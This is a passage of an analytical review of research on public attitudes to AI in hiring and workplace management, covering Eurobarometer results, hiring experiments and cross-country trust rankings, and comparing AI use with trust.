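| Gathering additional information on applicants | 43% | 50% | France 27%, Sweden 68% |
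| Selecting applicants | 36% | 57% | France 25%, Malta 52% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% | Germany 23%, Malta 64% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% | Germany 14%, Malta 63% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% | Denmark 2%, Poland 33% |

In the Commission's survey, 62 percent gave a positive answer to a general question about robots and AI at work, but a majority approved of only one of the eight specific uses. The Commission announced the results in February 2025 under the title *Commission survey shows most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*, which is true only of the general question.

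Acceptance was 7 points lower for software that selects applicants than for software that gathers information on them. The gap was 23 points in Sweden (45 versus 68 percent) but only 2 in France, because the French disliked both uses. Doubts about accuracy cannot fully explain the resistance to selection. Across the EU, 53 percent agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions at work, so at least 17 percent believed this but did not approve of software that selects applicants.

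The wording leaves some doubt about what people were judging. The Commission's definition of digital technologies included smartphones, laptops and video calls, so some respondents may have pictured a recruiter looking up a candidate online. Only the item on dismissal contained the word "automatically", which may account for part of its very low score. In a separate question, 74 percent thought it important to prohibit fully automated decisions in the workplace. The share ranged from 61 percent in Portugal to 85 percent in Austria and Luxembourg.

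Nordic respondents distinguished most sharply between uses. In Finland, 85 percent approved of technology that makes work safer and 4 percent approved of automatic dismissal, a gap of 81 points. The gap was 79 points in Sweden and 76 in Denmark, but only 22 in Romania. Response style is an unlikely cause of these gaps, since each one compares answers from the same people. Most respondents in Sweden (80 percent) and Denmark (76 percent) also viewed monitoring negatively, although 86 percent of Danes viewed robots and AI at work positively in general.

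*Beyond Positive Response Rates* (Roszkowska and Wachowicz, 2026) reanalysed the same data using the full range of answers, from "very positive" to "very negative". It combined the eight uses into one index from 0 to 1, on which Malta scored highest (0.556) and France lowest (0.401). The single index hides differences between uses. Sweden, for example, had the highest approval in the EU for gathering information on applicants and nearly the lowest for automatic dismissal. Roszkowska and Wachowicz attribute the Nordic pattern to high trust in institutions, which they say makes AI acceptable when it supports work and unacceptable when it limits autonomy, but the survey data do not test this explanation.

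### Students from 48 countries on AI managers

A much smaller study covers more countries. In *Bosses without a heart*, Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries and concluded that East Asians were more likely than Westerners to trust automated management. All the students attended Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in Japan and answered in the second half of 2020.

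An earlier version, *My Boss the Computer* (2021), lists the questions. Students said whether a manager should use AI to measure employees' performance, whether a manager should use it to screen applicants, and whether they themselves worried about their autonomy at work as AI spreads. The researchers averaged the three answers into one score. The first two questions describe a human manager using an AI tool, so the study measures attitudes to hybrid decisions more than to having a machine as a boss.

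The headline result, that 52 percent were concerned about being managed by AI, also needs care. The researchers divided students into those above and below "average", which seems to mean the sample's own average, and roughly half of any group falls below its own average. Their published model implies an average score of about 2.6 out of 5, so a cut at the midpoint of 3 would probably have put well over half the students in the worried group.

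The regional comparison rests on very few people, including 20 Europeans, 17 North Americans and 11 Africans. Mantello and colleagues report that 75 percent of the Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral, which is about 28 students. Among East Asians, 64 percent of Japanese, 56 percent of South Korean and 42 percent of Chinese students had a trusting attitude. People who move to Japan to study are also unlikely to be typical of their compatriots.

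Differences within the sample are more reliable. Students who rated themselves more familiar with AI were less worried. Business students and students from richer households were also less worried, though this pattern was less clear. Mantello and colleagues suggest that these two groups expect to become managers who will use these tools on others.

### An experiment in which the choice affected pay

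Unlike studies that ask for opinions about hypothetical hiring, *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) gave participants a financial stake in their choices. The online experiment had American participants, 744 in the role of workers and 754 in the role of managers.

Workers had two minutes for each of three tasks: solving visual puzzles from an intelligence test, counting zeros in a grid, and a "job" that mixed the two. Each worker then competed with another for a position and chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between them. Either would see the two workers' gender and their scores in the first two tasks. The winner earned an extra 50 pence. Managers could study the records of 20 workers first, and earned £2 if the person they hired did better in the job than the rival. They chose whether to make the hiring decisions themselves or delegate them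 to the algorithm, whose hires would determine their pay.

The algorithm picked the better worker 67 percent of the time and the managers 56 percent.

| Who chose | Condition | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Baseline | 47% |
| Workers | Algorithm ignores gender | 59% |
| Workers | Algorithm's formula disclosed | No significant increase |
| Managers | Baseline | 34% |
| Managers | Feedback on their own hiring record | 50% |
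| Managers | Algorithm's formula disclosed | No significant change |

Dargnies and colleagues call the 53 percent of workers who chose the manager algorithm-averse, though they note that the choice can be rational for some. With about 250 workers in each condition, the 47 percent who chose the algorithm are statistically indistinguishable from half. Self-interest would also produce a roughly even split, because the better worker in a pair gets the position 67 percent of the time from the algorithm and 56 percent from a manager. The weaker worker therefore has a better chance with a manager, 44 percent compared with 33 percent. Workers who were more confident in their performance did choose the algorithm more often.

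Managers generally had a clearer reason to delegate, because on average the algorithm picked the better worker more often than they did, though delegating was not the best choice for every manager. Two thirds kept the decision. Many overestimated how often they had hired the right person, and learning their actual record made them more willing to delegate. The managers who changed their minds were mostly those who stood to gain from it. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people saw an algorithm's mistakes rather than their own and became less willing to use it.

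Disclosing the formula did little for either group. Workers in that condition saw exactly how the algorithm predicted the job score:

Predicted score = 0.33 × task 1 + 0.39 × task 2 − 0.35 (men only) + 2.6

The algorithm had learned that women did better in the job than men with the same earlier scores. It predicts 8.01 for a man with 8 correct answers in each task and 8.03 for a woman with 7 and 8, so the woman gets the position. A clear formula can therefore give some people a reason to object. The researchers expected that men and women might react differently to the formula, and opposite reactions would partly cancel out in the average. The technical explanations in the 20-country study of trust also had almost no effect.

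Removing gender from the algorithm had a larger effect on workers, at 12 points, even though managers still saw each candidate's gender. Dargnies and colleagues conclude that people dislike profiling by gender. This implies that employers may win over more applicants by changing the information the software uses than by explaining how it works.

The difference between the two judges was worth only about 5 pence to a worker on average, and nobody's career depended on it. People who need a job may care more about being able to explain a gap in their CV, which the experiment did not allow with either judge.

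### When people compare the machine with a biased recruiter

In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) report a preregistered survey experiment in which 2,100 Hungarians considered hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Respondents were randomly assigned to versions that either involved a human or were supported by AI. They trusted the human versions more in every area except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

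Each respondent saw only one version, so they made no explicit comparison. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes what happens when people have to think about both. In a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, including Hungary, Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked how likely respondents thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI and by human recruiters. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first.

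People found AI less problematic if they had just thought about human recruiters, and became more critical of human recruiters after considering AI. The researchers gave them no evidence of bias in either, so raising the question was enough to make AI look better by comparison. This is consistent with the German result that the threat of unequal verdicts made the public more accepting of algorithms in court.

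The university's announcement gives the direction of the shift but not its size, which may be small. The shift is also in how much discrimination people expect, and someone who expects less from a machine may still want a person to decide. Stoeckel warns that promoters of AI could exploit the effect by emphasizing the failings of human recruiters instead of showing that a particular system is fair. That comparison would help employers that buy biased software as much as those that buy fair software.

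### Whether a human overseer prevents discrimination

Most Europeans want to rule out fully automated decisions at work, which would leave a person to approve what the software recommends. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test how much protection that person provides.

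The team first collected data from 500 people on how hard they worked at a task and how trustworthy they were in a game with money. They trained two AI systems on these data. One was trained only for accuracy and ended up favouring men and Germans. The other included protections for gender and nationality. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, either without AI or with a recommendation from one of the systems.

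Professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. The discriminatory system shifted their choices against women and Italians, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender-biased choices, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their decisions.

Interviews afterwards help to explain this. Participants tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases.

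Someone who judges one case at a time can hardly detect a bias, however attentive they are. Suppose software recommends the man in 60 of every 100 pairs of equally qualified male and female candidates. A recruiter who handles ten pairs will typically see it recommend six men, but a fair program would recommend six or more men 38 percent of the time. Detecting the bias requires counting hundreds of decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the outcomes of human and AI decisions together, in addition to individual review.

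Participants criticised the candidate characteristics and recommendation format used in the experiment, and recruiters with a full application and an interview might resist bad advice more often. Even so, the result gives people less reason to be reassured when a human approves a decision. Participants in the American court experiments considered a hybrid decision fair even when the judge barely looked at the case, and recruiters who do look may still pass on the machine's bias.

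### What employers use and what applicants know

In the Eurobarometer survey, 18 percent of people with a current or past job said their workplace had used digital technologies in hiring. Other uses were more common, and the table lists them beside the approval figures.

| Use | Reported at own workplace | Positive view |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | 30% | 67% |
| Work schedules | 29% | 49% (with allocating tasks) |
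| Monitoring workers | 24% | 31% |
| Assessing performance | 21% | 36% |
| Hiring | 18% | 36% |

Monitoring is 36 points less popular than safety technology but only 6 points less common. Employers seem to have responded only weakly to what the public likes across these uses.

The 18 percent figure is a rough guide to practice. It comes from workers, who may not know how their employer sorts applications, and it includes previous workplaces, some from years ago. The broad definition of digital technologies could inflate it. Because large employers have more workers, the share of workers who report a technology also differs from the share of employers who use it.

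Most claims about 2025 and 2026 are less precise. Li and Bitterly (2025), in *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?*, cite a forecast by the International Data Corporation, a market research firm, that 80 percent of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies will use AI to hire, fire or train employees within a few years. A company that uses AI only for training would count, so the forecast is weak evidence of how many employers now reject applicants by algorithm. Neither the forecast nor the 18 percent figure can be used as a current count. Li and Bitterly's own research found that workers trust AI managers less than human ones.

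More workers now use AI themselves. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30 percent of more than 70,000 workers surveyed used AI. Their experiences were largely positive, but technologies that monitor and manage workers can increase stress.

Employers often do not tell workers that they use digital technologies to manage activities at work. In the 2024 survey, 49 percent of employed people said their employer had informed them about this use, and 18 percent had received a detailed explanation that covered their rights. Among employers and managers, 53 percent said they had made sure that staff were informed, and 22 percent said they had explained it in detail.

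These figures cover only people who were hired. Rejected applicants have no colleagues to ask and usually get a short, generic message. Some assume that a machine is reading their applications, and Mantello and colleagues mention that applicants change their wording to suit it and that many online videos teach them how.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles job applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation profiles them. It also gives them a right, with exceptions, to avoid significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But applicants can use these rights only if they know about the software, and an employer can argue that the second right does not apply if a recruiter approves the shortlist.

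### Why disapproval need not slow adoption

Bambauer and Risch's respondents could switch from an algorithm to a human, and the workers in the hiring experiment chose their judge. Real applicants rarely have such a choice, so their disapproval affects an employer only if they withdraw, complain or warn others.

An employer who receives 400 applications for one post would need about 33 hours to read each for five minutes, and software reduces that to almost nothing. If a quarter of applicants withdrew because of the software, 300 would remain. The employer would lose out only if the best candidate were among those who left, and would probably never find out. Dargnies and colleagues cite a study by Kaibel and colleagues in which people found organisations less attractive when an algorithm did the hiring, so the harm to employers is real, but it is spread thinly and hard to see. They also cite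 a finding by Bigman and colleagues that people are less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a human, which may limit the damage to an employer's reputation when its software discriminates.

People who evaluate workers and applicants also like the technology more than the people they evaluate. In the Eurobarometer survey, managers, the self-employed and other white-collar workers were the most positive about most of the eight uses. Between 49 and 53 percent of them approved of software that collects and stores workers' data, compared with 35 percent of unemployed people, who are the most likely to be screened by a program.

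A different obstacle may be managers themselves, who in the hiring experiment were more reluctant than workers to let the algorithm decide. But those managers were giving up their own judgment, whereas an executive who buys screening software mostly replaces the judgment of recruiters. Logg and colleagues found that people favour an algorithm more readily over someone else's judgment than over their own, so the executive may find the decision easier than the recruiter would.

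Employees have more influence than applicants because they can leave, and in many European countries unions or works councils negotiate for them. In the Eurobarometer survey, 77 percent thought it important that workers and their representatives have a say when employers design or introduce new technology. Applicants do not know one another and have no such representatives. They gain influence when skilled workers are scarce, because employers with few applicants are reluctant to lose any. Otherwise they depend mainly on the law, including the EU's AI Act, which classes AI used in recruitment as high-risk.

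## How stable the attitudes and the country rankings are

Most of the findings so far come from surveys conducted only once. The Eurobarometer interviews took place in spring 2024, and Busch and colleagues questioned hospital patients in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. National levels may have changed since, but the order of countries may be the same if opinion shifted similarly everywhere. An unchanged national average can also include people who changed their minds in opposite directions, or who would have answered differently if the question had been worded another way.

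### National levels since 2022

The polling company Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 for its yearly AI Monitor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the results with the three earlier waves. The table gives the average share of people who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
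| AI products and services make me excited | – | 54% | 53% | 53% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 64% | 67% | 67% | 68% |

Nervousness rose by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included ChatGPT's release, and has hardly changed since. Surveys from before the rise, such as Mantello and colleagues' study of students in 2020, may therefore reflect a calmer public than today's. Those from 2023 are probably a better guide to current attitudes.

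Smaller changes in the average are weaker evidence of a change in attitudes, because the set of countries differs from wave to wave. For 2025, the AI Index includes China, which the published Ipsos report leaves out. In the Ipsos report, an average of 55 percent expected AI to improve the time it takes them to get things done. Adding China, at 78 percent, gives (30 × 55 + 78) ÷ 31 ≈ 56 percent, the figure in the AI Index. Since adding one country can raise the average by about a point, a changed mix of countries could account for part of the four-point rise in the share who see more benefits than drawbacks.

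Changes within a single country are noisier. Ipsos puts the margin of error at 5 points for a sample of 500 and 3.5 points for 1,000. The margin for a change between two such samples is about 1.4 times larger, or roughly 7 and 5 points. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country and far outside the margin. Since 2022, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks has risen by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, also outside the margin, while the 5-point rise in Britain is borderline.

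British government surveys show a similar shift at about the same time. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) is the fourth report in a series by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 4,000 online respondents in each wave. The share who expected AI to have a positive effect on healthcare was 57 percent in summer 2022, 51 percent in August 2023 and 52 percent in summer 2024. When asked for one word to describe how they feel about AI, people most often said "scary" in 2024, with 444 of 3,225 valid answers, or 14 percent. In 2022, 292 people chose it, which would be the same share only if about 2,100 people, fewer than half of that wave's online sample, had given a valid answer. The share who used a chatbot for personal purposes at least once a month rose from 34 to 40 percent in the year to summer 2024.

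The same series shows how a change in the question can look like a change of opinion. In 2023, 14 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25 percent expected a negative one and 58 percent were neutral, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. A year later the figures were 43, 33 and about 20 percent. Opinion is very unlikely to have polarised that fast. DSIT had revised the question to ask about effects on the respondent as well as on society, and the two reports probably grouped the answers differently.

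### Trust and use in the United States and elsewhere

In the United States, trust in AI has recently fallen while use has grown. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from the polling firm Morning Consult. The share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026.

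Trust in particular AI brands has fallen much less. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand to do the right thing and calculates net trust by subtracting the share who distrust it from the share who trust it. Average net trust across ten brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Between April 2025 and April 2026, seven of the ten brands lost net trust and three gained, for an average change of −1.4 points.

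Much of the fall since October came from Democrats, whose average net trust fell from above 12 to 7.4, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Generational change may not reverse the trend. In almost every country that Morning Consult tracks, people over 65 trust ChatGPT least, but in the United States the youngest adults trust it almost as little (12.9 against 10.3).

Outside the English-speaking countries, trust in ChatGPT is mostly rising. Laughlin reports yearly changes for 15 countries, and net trust fell only in the United States (−1.4), Canada (−3.1) and Australia (−6.5). India's score rose by 9.9 points to 72.5 while Australia's fell to 6.7, so the gap between them grew from 49 to 66 points in a year. Gillespie and colleagues, by contrast, found that willingness to rely on AI fell in 17 countries between 2022 and 2024. The two studies cover different periods and countries, and trusting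 a familiar product is easier than relying on AI in general.

### The order of countries in one survey

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. To calculate it, rank the countries in both lists, take the difference d between each country's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For n countries:

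Rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The table applies this to the 22 countries in both the Ipsos and Morning Consult data, with ranks in brackets. The Ipsos figures are the share of people who expected the growing use of AI to improve their health within three to five years. The ChatGPT figures are net trust in April 2026. Countries with equal shares get the average of their ranks, so Brazil and Turkey, in eighth and ninth place, each get 8.5.

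| Country | Ipsos 2024 | Ipsos 2025 | ChatGPT 2026 | d², Ipsos 2024 and 2025 | d², Ipsos 2025 and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 51% (3) | 60% (1) | 54.8 (3) | 4 | 4 |
| Thailand | 51% (3) | 59% (2) | 45.7 (8) | 1 | 36 |
| South Africa | 49% (6) | 55% (3) | 50.2 (5) | 9 | 4 |
| Mexico | 56% (1) | 52% (4) | 47.8 (6) | 9 | 4 |
| India | 51% (3) | 50% (5) | 72.5 (1) | 4 | 16 |
| Colombia | 49% (6) | 47% (6) | 54.6 (4) | 0 | 4 |
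| Argentina | 49% (6) | 46% (7) | 43.2 (9) | 1 | 4 |
| Brazil | 44% (8) | 43% (8.5) | 55.5 (2) | 0.25 | 42.25 |
| Turkey | 43% (9) | 43% (8.5) | 38.9 (10) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| France | 39% (10) | 41% (10) | 19.9 (16) | 0 | 36 |
| South Korea | 35% (12) | 34% (11) | 47.1 (7) | 1 | 16 |
| Italy | 38% (11) | 33% (12) | 21.2 (14) | 1 | 4 |
| Spain | 33% (13) | 31% (14.5) | 35.8 (11) | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| Britain | 30% (14) | 31% (14.5) | 11.2 (18) | 0.25 | 12.25 |
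| Australia | 29% (15) | 31% (14.5) | 6.7 (21) | 0.25 | 42.25 |
| United States | 28% (16) | 31% (14.5) | 18.0 (17) | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| Germany | 27% (17) | 26% (17) | 21.8 (12) | 0 | 25 |
| Poland | 24% (19.5) | 25% (19) | 21.3 (13) | 0.25 | 36 |
| Canada | 24% (19.5) | 25% (19) | 3.0 (22) | 0.25 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 25% (18) | 25% (19) | 10.0 (20) | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden | 21% (21) | 23% (21) | 10.5 (19) | 0 | 4 |
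| Japan | 19% (22) | 18% (22) | 21.0 (15) | 0 | 49 |
| **Sum** | | | | **37** | **369.5** |

The rank correlation between the two Ipsos waves is 1 − (6 × 37) ÷ (22 × 483) ≈ 0.98, so the order of countries barely changed in a year. Using the 2023 figures instead of the 2024 ones gives 0.95, so the order was also stable over two years.

The order in Morning Consult's data is also fairly stable. I calculated net trust in ChatGPT in April 2025 for 15 countries by subtracting each yearly change from the 2026 score, and the correlation between the two years is 0.94. But a small change in score can move a country several places in the middle of such a ranking. The United States dropped from seventh to eleventh although its score fell by only 1.4 points, because Germany, Poland, Italy and France had been just behind it.

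### The order of countries in two surveys

The correlation between the country rankings in the 2025 Ipsos survey and Morning Consult's 2026 data is 1 − (6 × 369.5) ÷ 10,626 ≈ 0.79. That is high given that the surveys were a year apart and one was about health while the other was about a brand.

Almost all of this agreement comes from the difference between two groups of countries. The top nine countries in the table, from Indonesia to Turkey, score higher than most of the other 13 in both surveys. The correlation between the surveys is only about 0.2 within the top nine and about 0.3 within the other 13, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few countries. Indonesians are more positive about AI than Swedes in both surveys, but whether Thais are more positive than Brazilians depends on the survey.

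Several countries have nearly the same scores, so their order is partly due to chance. Germany, Poland, Italy, Japan and France are within 2 points of one another in net trust. With 700 respondents, Morning Consult's smallest monthly sample, the margin of error for such a score is about 6 points. Other differences may reflect real change. Japan ranks last in the Ipsos survey and fifteenth for ChatGPT, and Laughlin reports that the share of Japanese people using ChatGPT rose by 15.5 points between the two surveys.

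Surveys can also agree because they share a bias. Ipsos warns that its samples in some countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, or cover only part of the urban population. This applies to eight of the top nine countries and to none of the other 13, so part of the gap between the groups may come from sampling. Sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Argentina, the only one of the top nine whose sample can be considered representative, is at 46 percent, while France, the highest of the other 13, is at 41 percent.

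A country's rank also depends on the question. South Koreans were the least likely of the 30 nationalities to expect AI to improve their jobs (18 percent), but 75 percent said AI had already profoundly changed their daily lives, one of the highest shares. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Brazilians. Yet Brazil has the second-highest trust in ChatGPT of the 22 countries above.

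### India's contradictory results

India is the clearest example of a country whose rank depends on the measure. Dong and colleagues found it among the three countries most afraid of AI in six occupations, but it ranked second in trust in both the 47-country survey and Morning Consult's data. According to Apeejay News, 65 percent of Indians in the 2025 Ipsos survey were excited about AI and 66 percent were nervous, so at least 31 percent were both.

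Another contrast comes from an experiment by Vishakha Agrawal, Serhiy Kandul, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, summarised in *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023). They recruited 351 people from OECD countries and 302 from India to play a simulation in which they tried to save as many lives as possible in a rescue operation or to minimise deaths in a military one. Each participant made four decisions with advice from a human expert and four with advice from an AI, in random order. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options, weighing the best average result against the best chance of helping at least one person. For example, one plan might save many people but will probably save none, while another will almost certainly save a few.

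Afterwards, participants rated how capable and how moral each adviser was. Indian participants trusted the human's abilities more than the AI's, while those from OECD countries trusted the AI's more. Indian participants also held the AI, its programmer and its producer highly responsible for the outcome, but the OECD group was reluctant to do so. The difference in trust hardly affected what people did, since neither group showed much preference for following one adviser over the other.

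Response style could explain some of these findings but not others.

| Finding about India | Could a habit of agreeing or giving high ratings explain it? |
|---|---|
| High fear of AI and high trust in it | Yes, because it would raise both |
| Large shares both excited and nervous | Yes. Excitement minus nervousness is −1 point in India and +1 on average across countries, so India is close to typical |
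| High responsibility for the AI, its programmer and its producer | Yes, because all three ratings are high |
| More trust in the human's abilities than the AI's | No, because it would raise both ratings and leave their order unchanged |
| Fewest people who prefer human-driven advertising videos (47%, against 62% on average) | No, because respondents chose between human-driven and AI-driven content |
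| A 14-point rise in nervousness in one year | No, unless the habit itself changed |

The choice between advertising videos suggests that Indians really are more open to AI than people in most other countries, at least for low-stakes content. But even in India, more people preferred human-driven videos (47 percent) than AI-driven ones (40 percent).

Differences in recruitment and interviewing are another possible cause. In the Ipsos survey, interviewers questioned about 1,800 of the 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, while people in other countries answered online. People may be more inclined to agree in person. Agrawal and colleagues recruited Indians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the OECD group through Prolific, two websites with different pools of paid participants, so their result is weak evidence about Indians in general.

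### Judging a human and an AI separately or side by side

People's answers can change depending on whether they see one decision-maker or two. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a colleague known for selfishness. The researchers chose this case because people are unsure how to judge it, so their reaction to someone else's verdict depends on more than whether they agree with it.

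In the first experiment, participants rated the refusal themselves, and most ratings were close to neutral. They then read a verdict from either a human or an AI manager that the refusal was good or bad. Participants accepted the verdicts of human and AI managers about equally.

In the second experiment, participants who saw two managers disagree preferred the AI's verdict to the human's when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the human approved and the AI condemned it. The researchers suggest that a human who approves may seem to endorse revenge, while an AI may seem only to apply a rule, but they did not test this. The result also needs repeating because the experiment had at least four kinds of pairing (a human and an AI with either one approving, two humans, and two AIs), and four tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 19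 percent chance of at least one false positive.

In the University of Exeter's survey, people similarly saw AI hiring more favourably after thinking about human recruiters. National ratings of trust in AI don't include that comparison with humans.

People's standards for a good decision seem steadier than their preference for a human or a machine. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson had about 9,000 Americans each compare ten pairs of decision-makers who release defendants before trial or approve loans. Depending on their group, respondents saw two humans, two algorithms or one of each. All three groups cared most about how often released defendants committed crimes or borrowers failed to repay. They cared less about how often defendants were wrongly jailed or loans wrongly refused, and least about differences in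 these errors between white and minority people. In the crime scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap between the white and minority error rates about as much as cutting both rates by 3 points. The preference for a human over an algorithm varied widely between respondents.

### Features of AI that change people's answers

In Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis of what affects acceptance of AI, coders rather than the original participants rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how much the task needed a personal approach, according to MIT Sloan. The ratings therefore partly reflect what the coders thought AI could do. As AI improves, people may come to see it as more capable at some tasks than the coders did, and their attitudes to using it for those tasks could change even if their values stay the same.

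In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance depends on an AI's capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seems. National surveys usually ask about "AI" without specifying these features, so respondents have to imagine them, and what they imagine changes over time. In the British surveys, the number of people who answered "robot" when asked for a word about AI fell from 228 in 2022 to 103 in 2024. Some of the change in attitudes between survey waves may therefore come from people picturing a different machine.

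### Asking the same people again

Polls that question a new sample each year cannot show how individuals change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed the same 114 people for over a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and negative attitudes to it weakened. A poll that subtracts negative answers from positive ones could miss these declines because they would partly cancel out. Average motivation for using AI fell, but the differences between people remained stable, much as the order of countries in the Ipsos surveys holds when national levels change.

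A panel of 114 people is large enough to reliably detect only average changes of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, and these participants rated their attitudes instead of choosing between a human and a machine. Researchers could measure how consistent such choices are by asking the same people to choose twice, a few weeks apart, before their opinions had much time to change. If a fifth of respondents switched sides, a 5-point difference between countries would be little evidence of how firmly people in either country held their views.

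## Whether attitudes predict where AI gets authority first

Surveys broadly agree that people in India, Indonesia and Brazil are more positive about AI than people in Sweden and Canada. If attitudes decided where machines get authority, AI would be deployed more in the first three countries. Whether it is depends partly on who makes the choice. A person can choose to rely on a chatbot, but an employer decides whether to use AI to assess job applicants, and a government has to permit driverless taxis before anyone can ride in one.

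### Trust and use across countries

People decide for themselves whether to use chatbots, so attitudes should matter most for chatbot use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used generative AI. The estimates are based on usage data from Microsoft's platforms, adjusted for device market share, internet access and population. The estimated world average was 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

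The table compares six countries with attitude figures from Ipsos and Morning Consult. Microsoft's figure for South Africa was reported by IT-Online, and its figure for Thailand by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

| Country | Expect AI to improve their health (2025) | Net trust in ChatGPT (April 2026) | Used generative AI (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 59% | 45.7 | 12.4% |
| South Africa | 55% | 50.2 | 23.1% |
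| France | 41% | 19.9 | 47.8% |
| South Korea | 34% | 47.1 | 37.1% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 10.0 | 42.1% |
| Canada | 25% | 3.0 | 37.3% |

Of the ten countries that trust ChatGPT most, only South Korea is among the 25 with the highest AI use in Microsoft's ranking. Eleven of the other twelve countries in Morning Consult's data are among the 25, and Japan is the exception. French respondents were among the most critical in the EU of AI at work, yet *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (Rakt, 2026) reports that AI use in France had reached 49.6 percent in the next quarter, the fourth-highest share in the world.

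Income explains much of this. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the paper behind Microsoft's method, found that AI use rises with national income per person, and trust tends to be lower in richer countries. A fairer test compares countries with similar incomes. The 13 countries that ranked lowest in the 2025 Ipsos data are all wealthy, and among them the rank correlation between trust in ChatGPT and use is −0.25. With 13 countries, it would have to exceed about 0.56 in either direction to be statistically significant, so there is no detectable link.

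Internet access also accounts for a good part of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South. Microsoft estimates that 27.5 percent of people in the North and 15.4 percent in the South use generative AI, but 90.1 percent are online in the North and only 65.7 percent in the South. Among people who are online, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South use it. The South is more trusting but still uses AI less. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use of the chatbot Claude also rises with income, and lists trust as one of five possible reasons, along with digital infrastructure, the mix of jobs, regulation and awareness.

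Microsoft's ranking has its own errors. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in 2025 that 48.4 percent of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest share in the EU, but Microsoft puts Denmark at 31.2 percent, behind eight other EU members. An error of 17 points could completely reorder the wealthy countries, but it could not close the 35-point gap between France and Thailand.

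The choice of survey can reverse a ranking. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark with Romania, which had the lowest use in the EU at 17.8 percent. Yet in the online panels of the 47-country survey, slightly more Romanians than Danes reported using AI regularly (62 against 57 percent). Graduates made up 56 percent of the Romanian panel, and 42.7 percent of Romanians aged 25 to 64 with a degree had used generative AI, compared with 2.6 percent of those with little education. The same sampling problem probably explains why use appears to follow trust in some surveys. Stanford HAI notes that more than 80 percent of employees in India, China and Nigeria report regular use of AI at work, in contrast to the data on whole populations.

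Danes and Romanians trusted AI about equally (41 and 45 percent), despite the large difference in use. Between October 2023 and December 2025, the share of Danes using generative AI privately rose from 33 to 62 percent, but a Danish research centre's index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41 on a scale up to 1.

Within a country, people who trust AI more tend to use it more. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found that, among 934 people, a difference of one standard deviation in trust was associated with a difference of about 0.3 in frequency of use. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) found that American users of generative AI expected more good from AI than non-users did, but did not establish whether use raises optimism or optimists are more likely to use it. Trust may therefore help predict which Danes use AI, even though it does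 not predict that Danes use it more than Romanians do.

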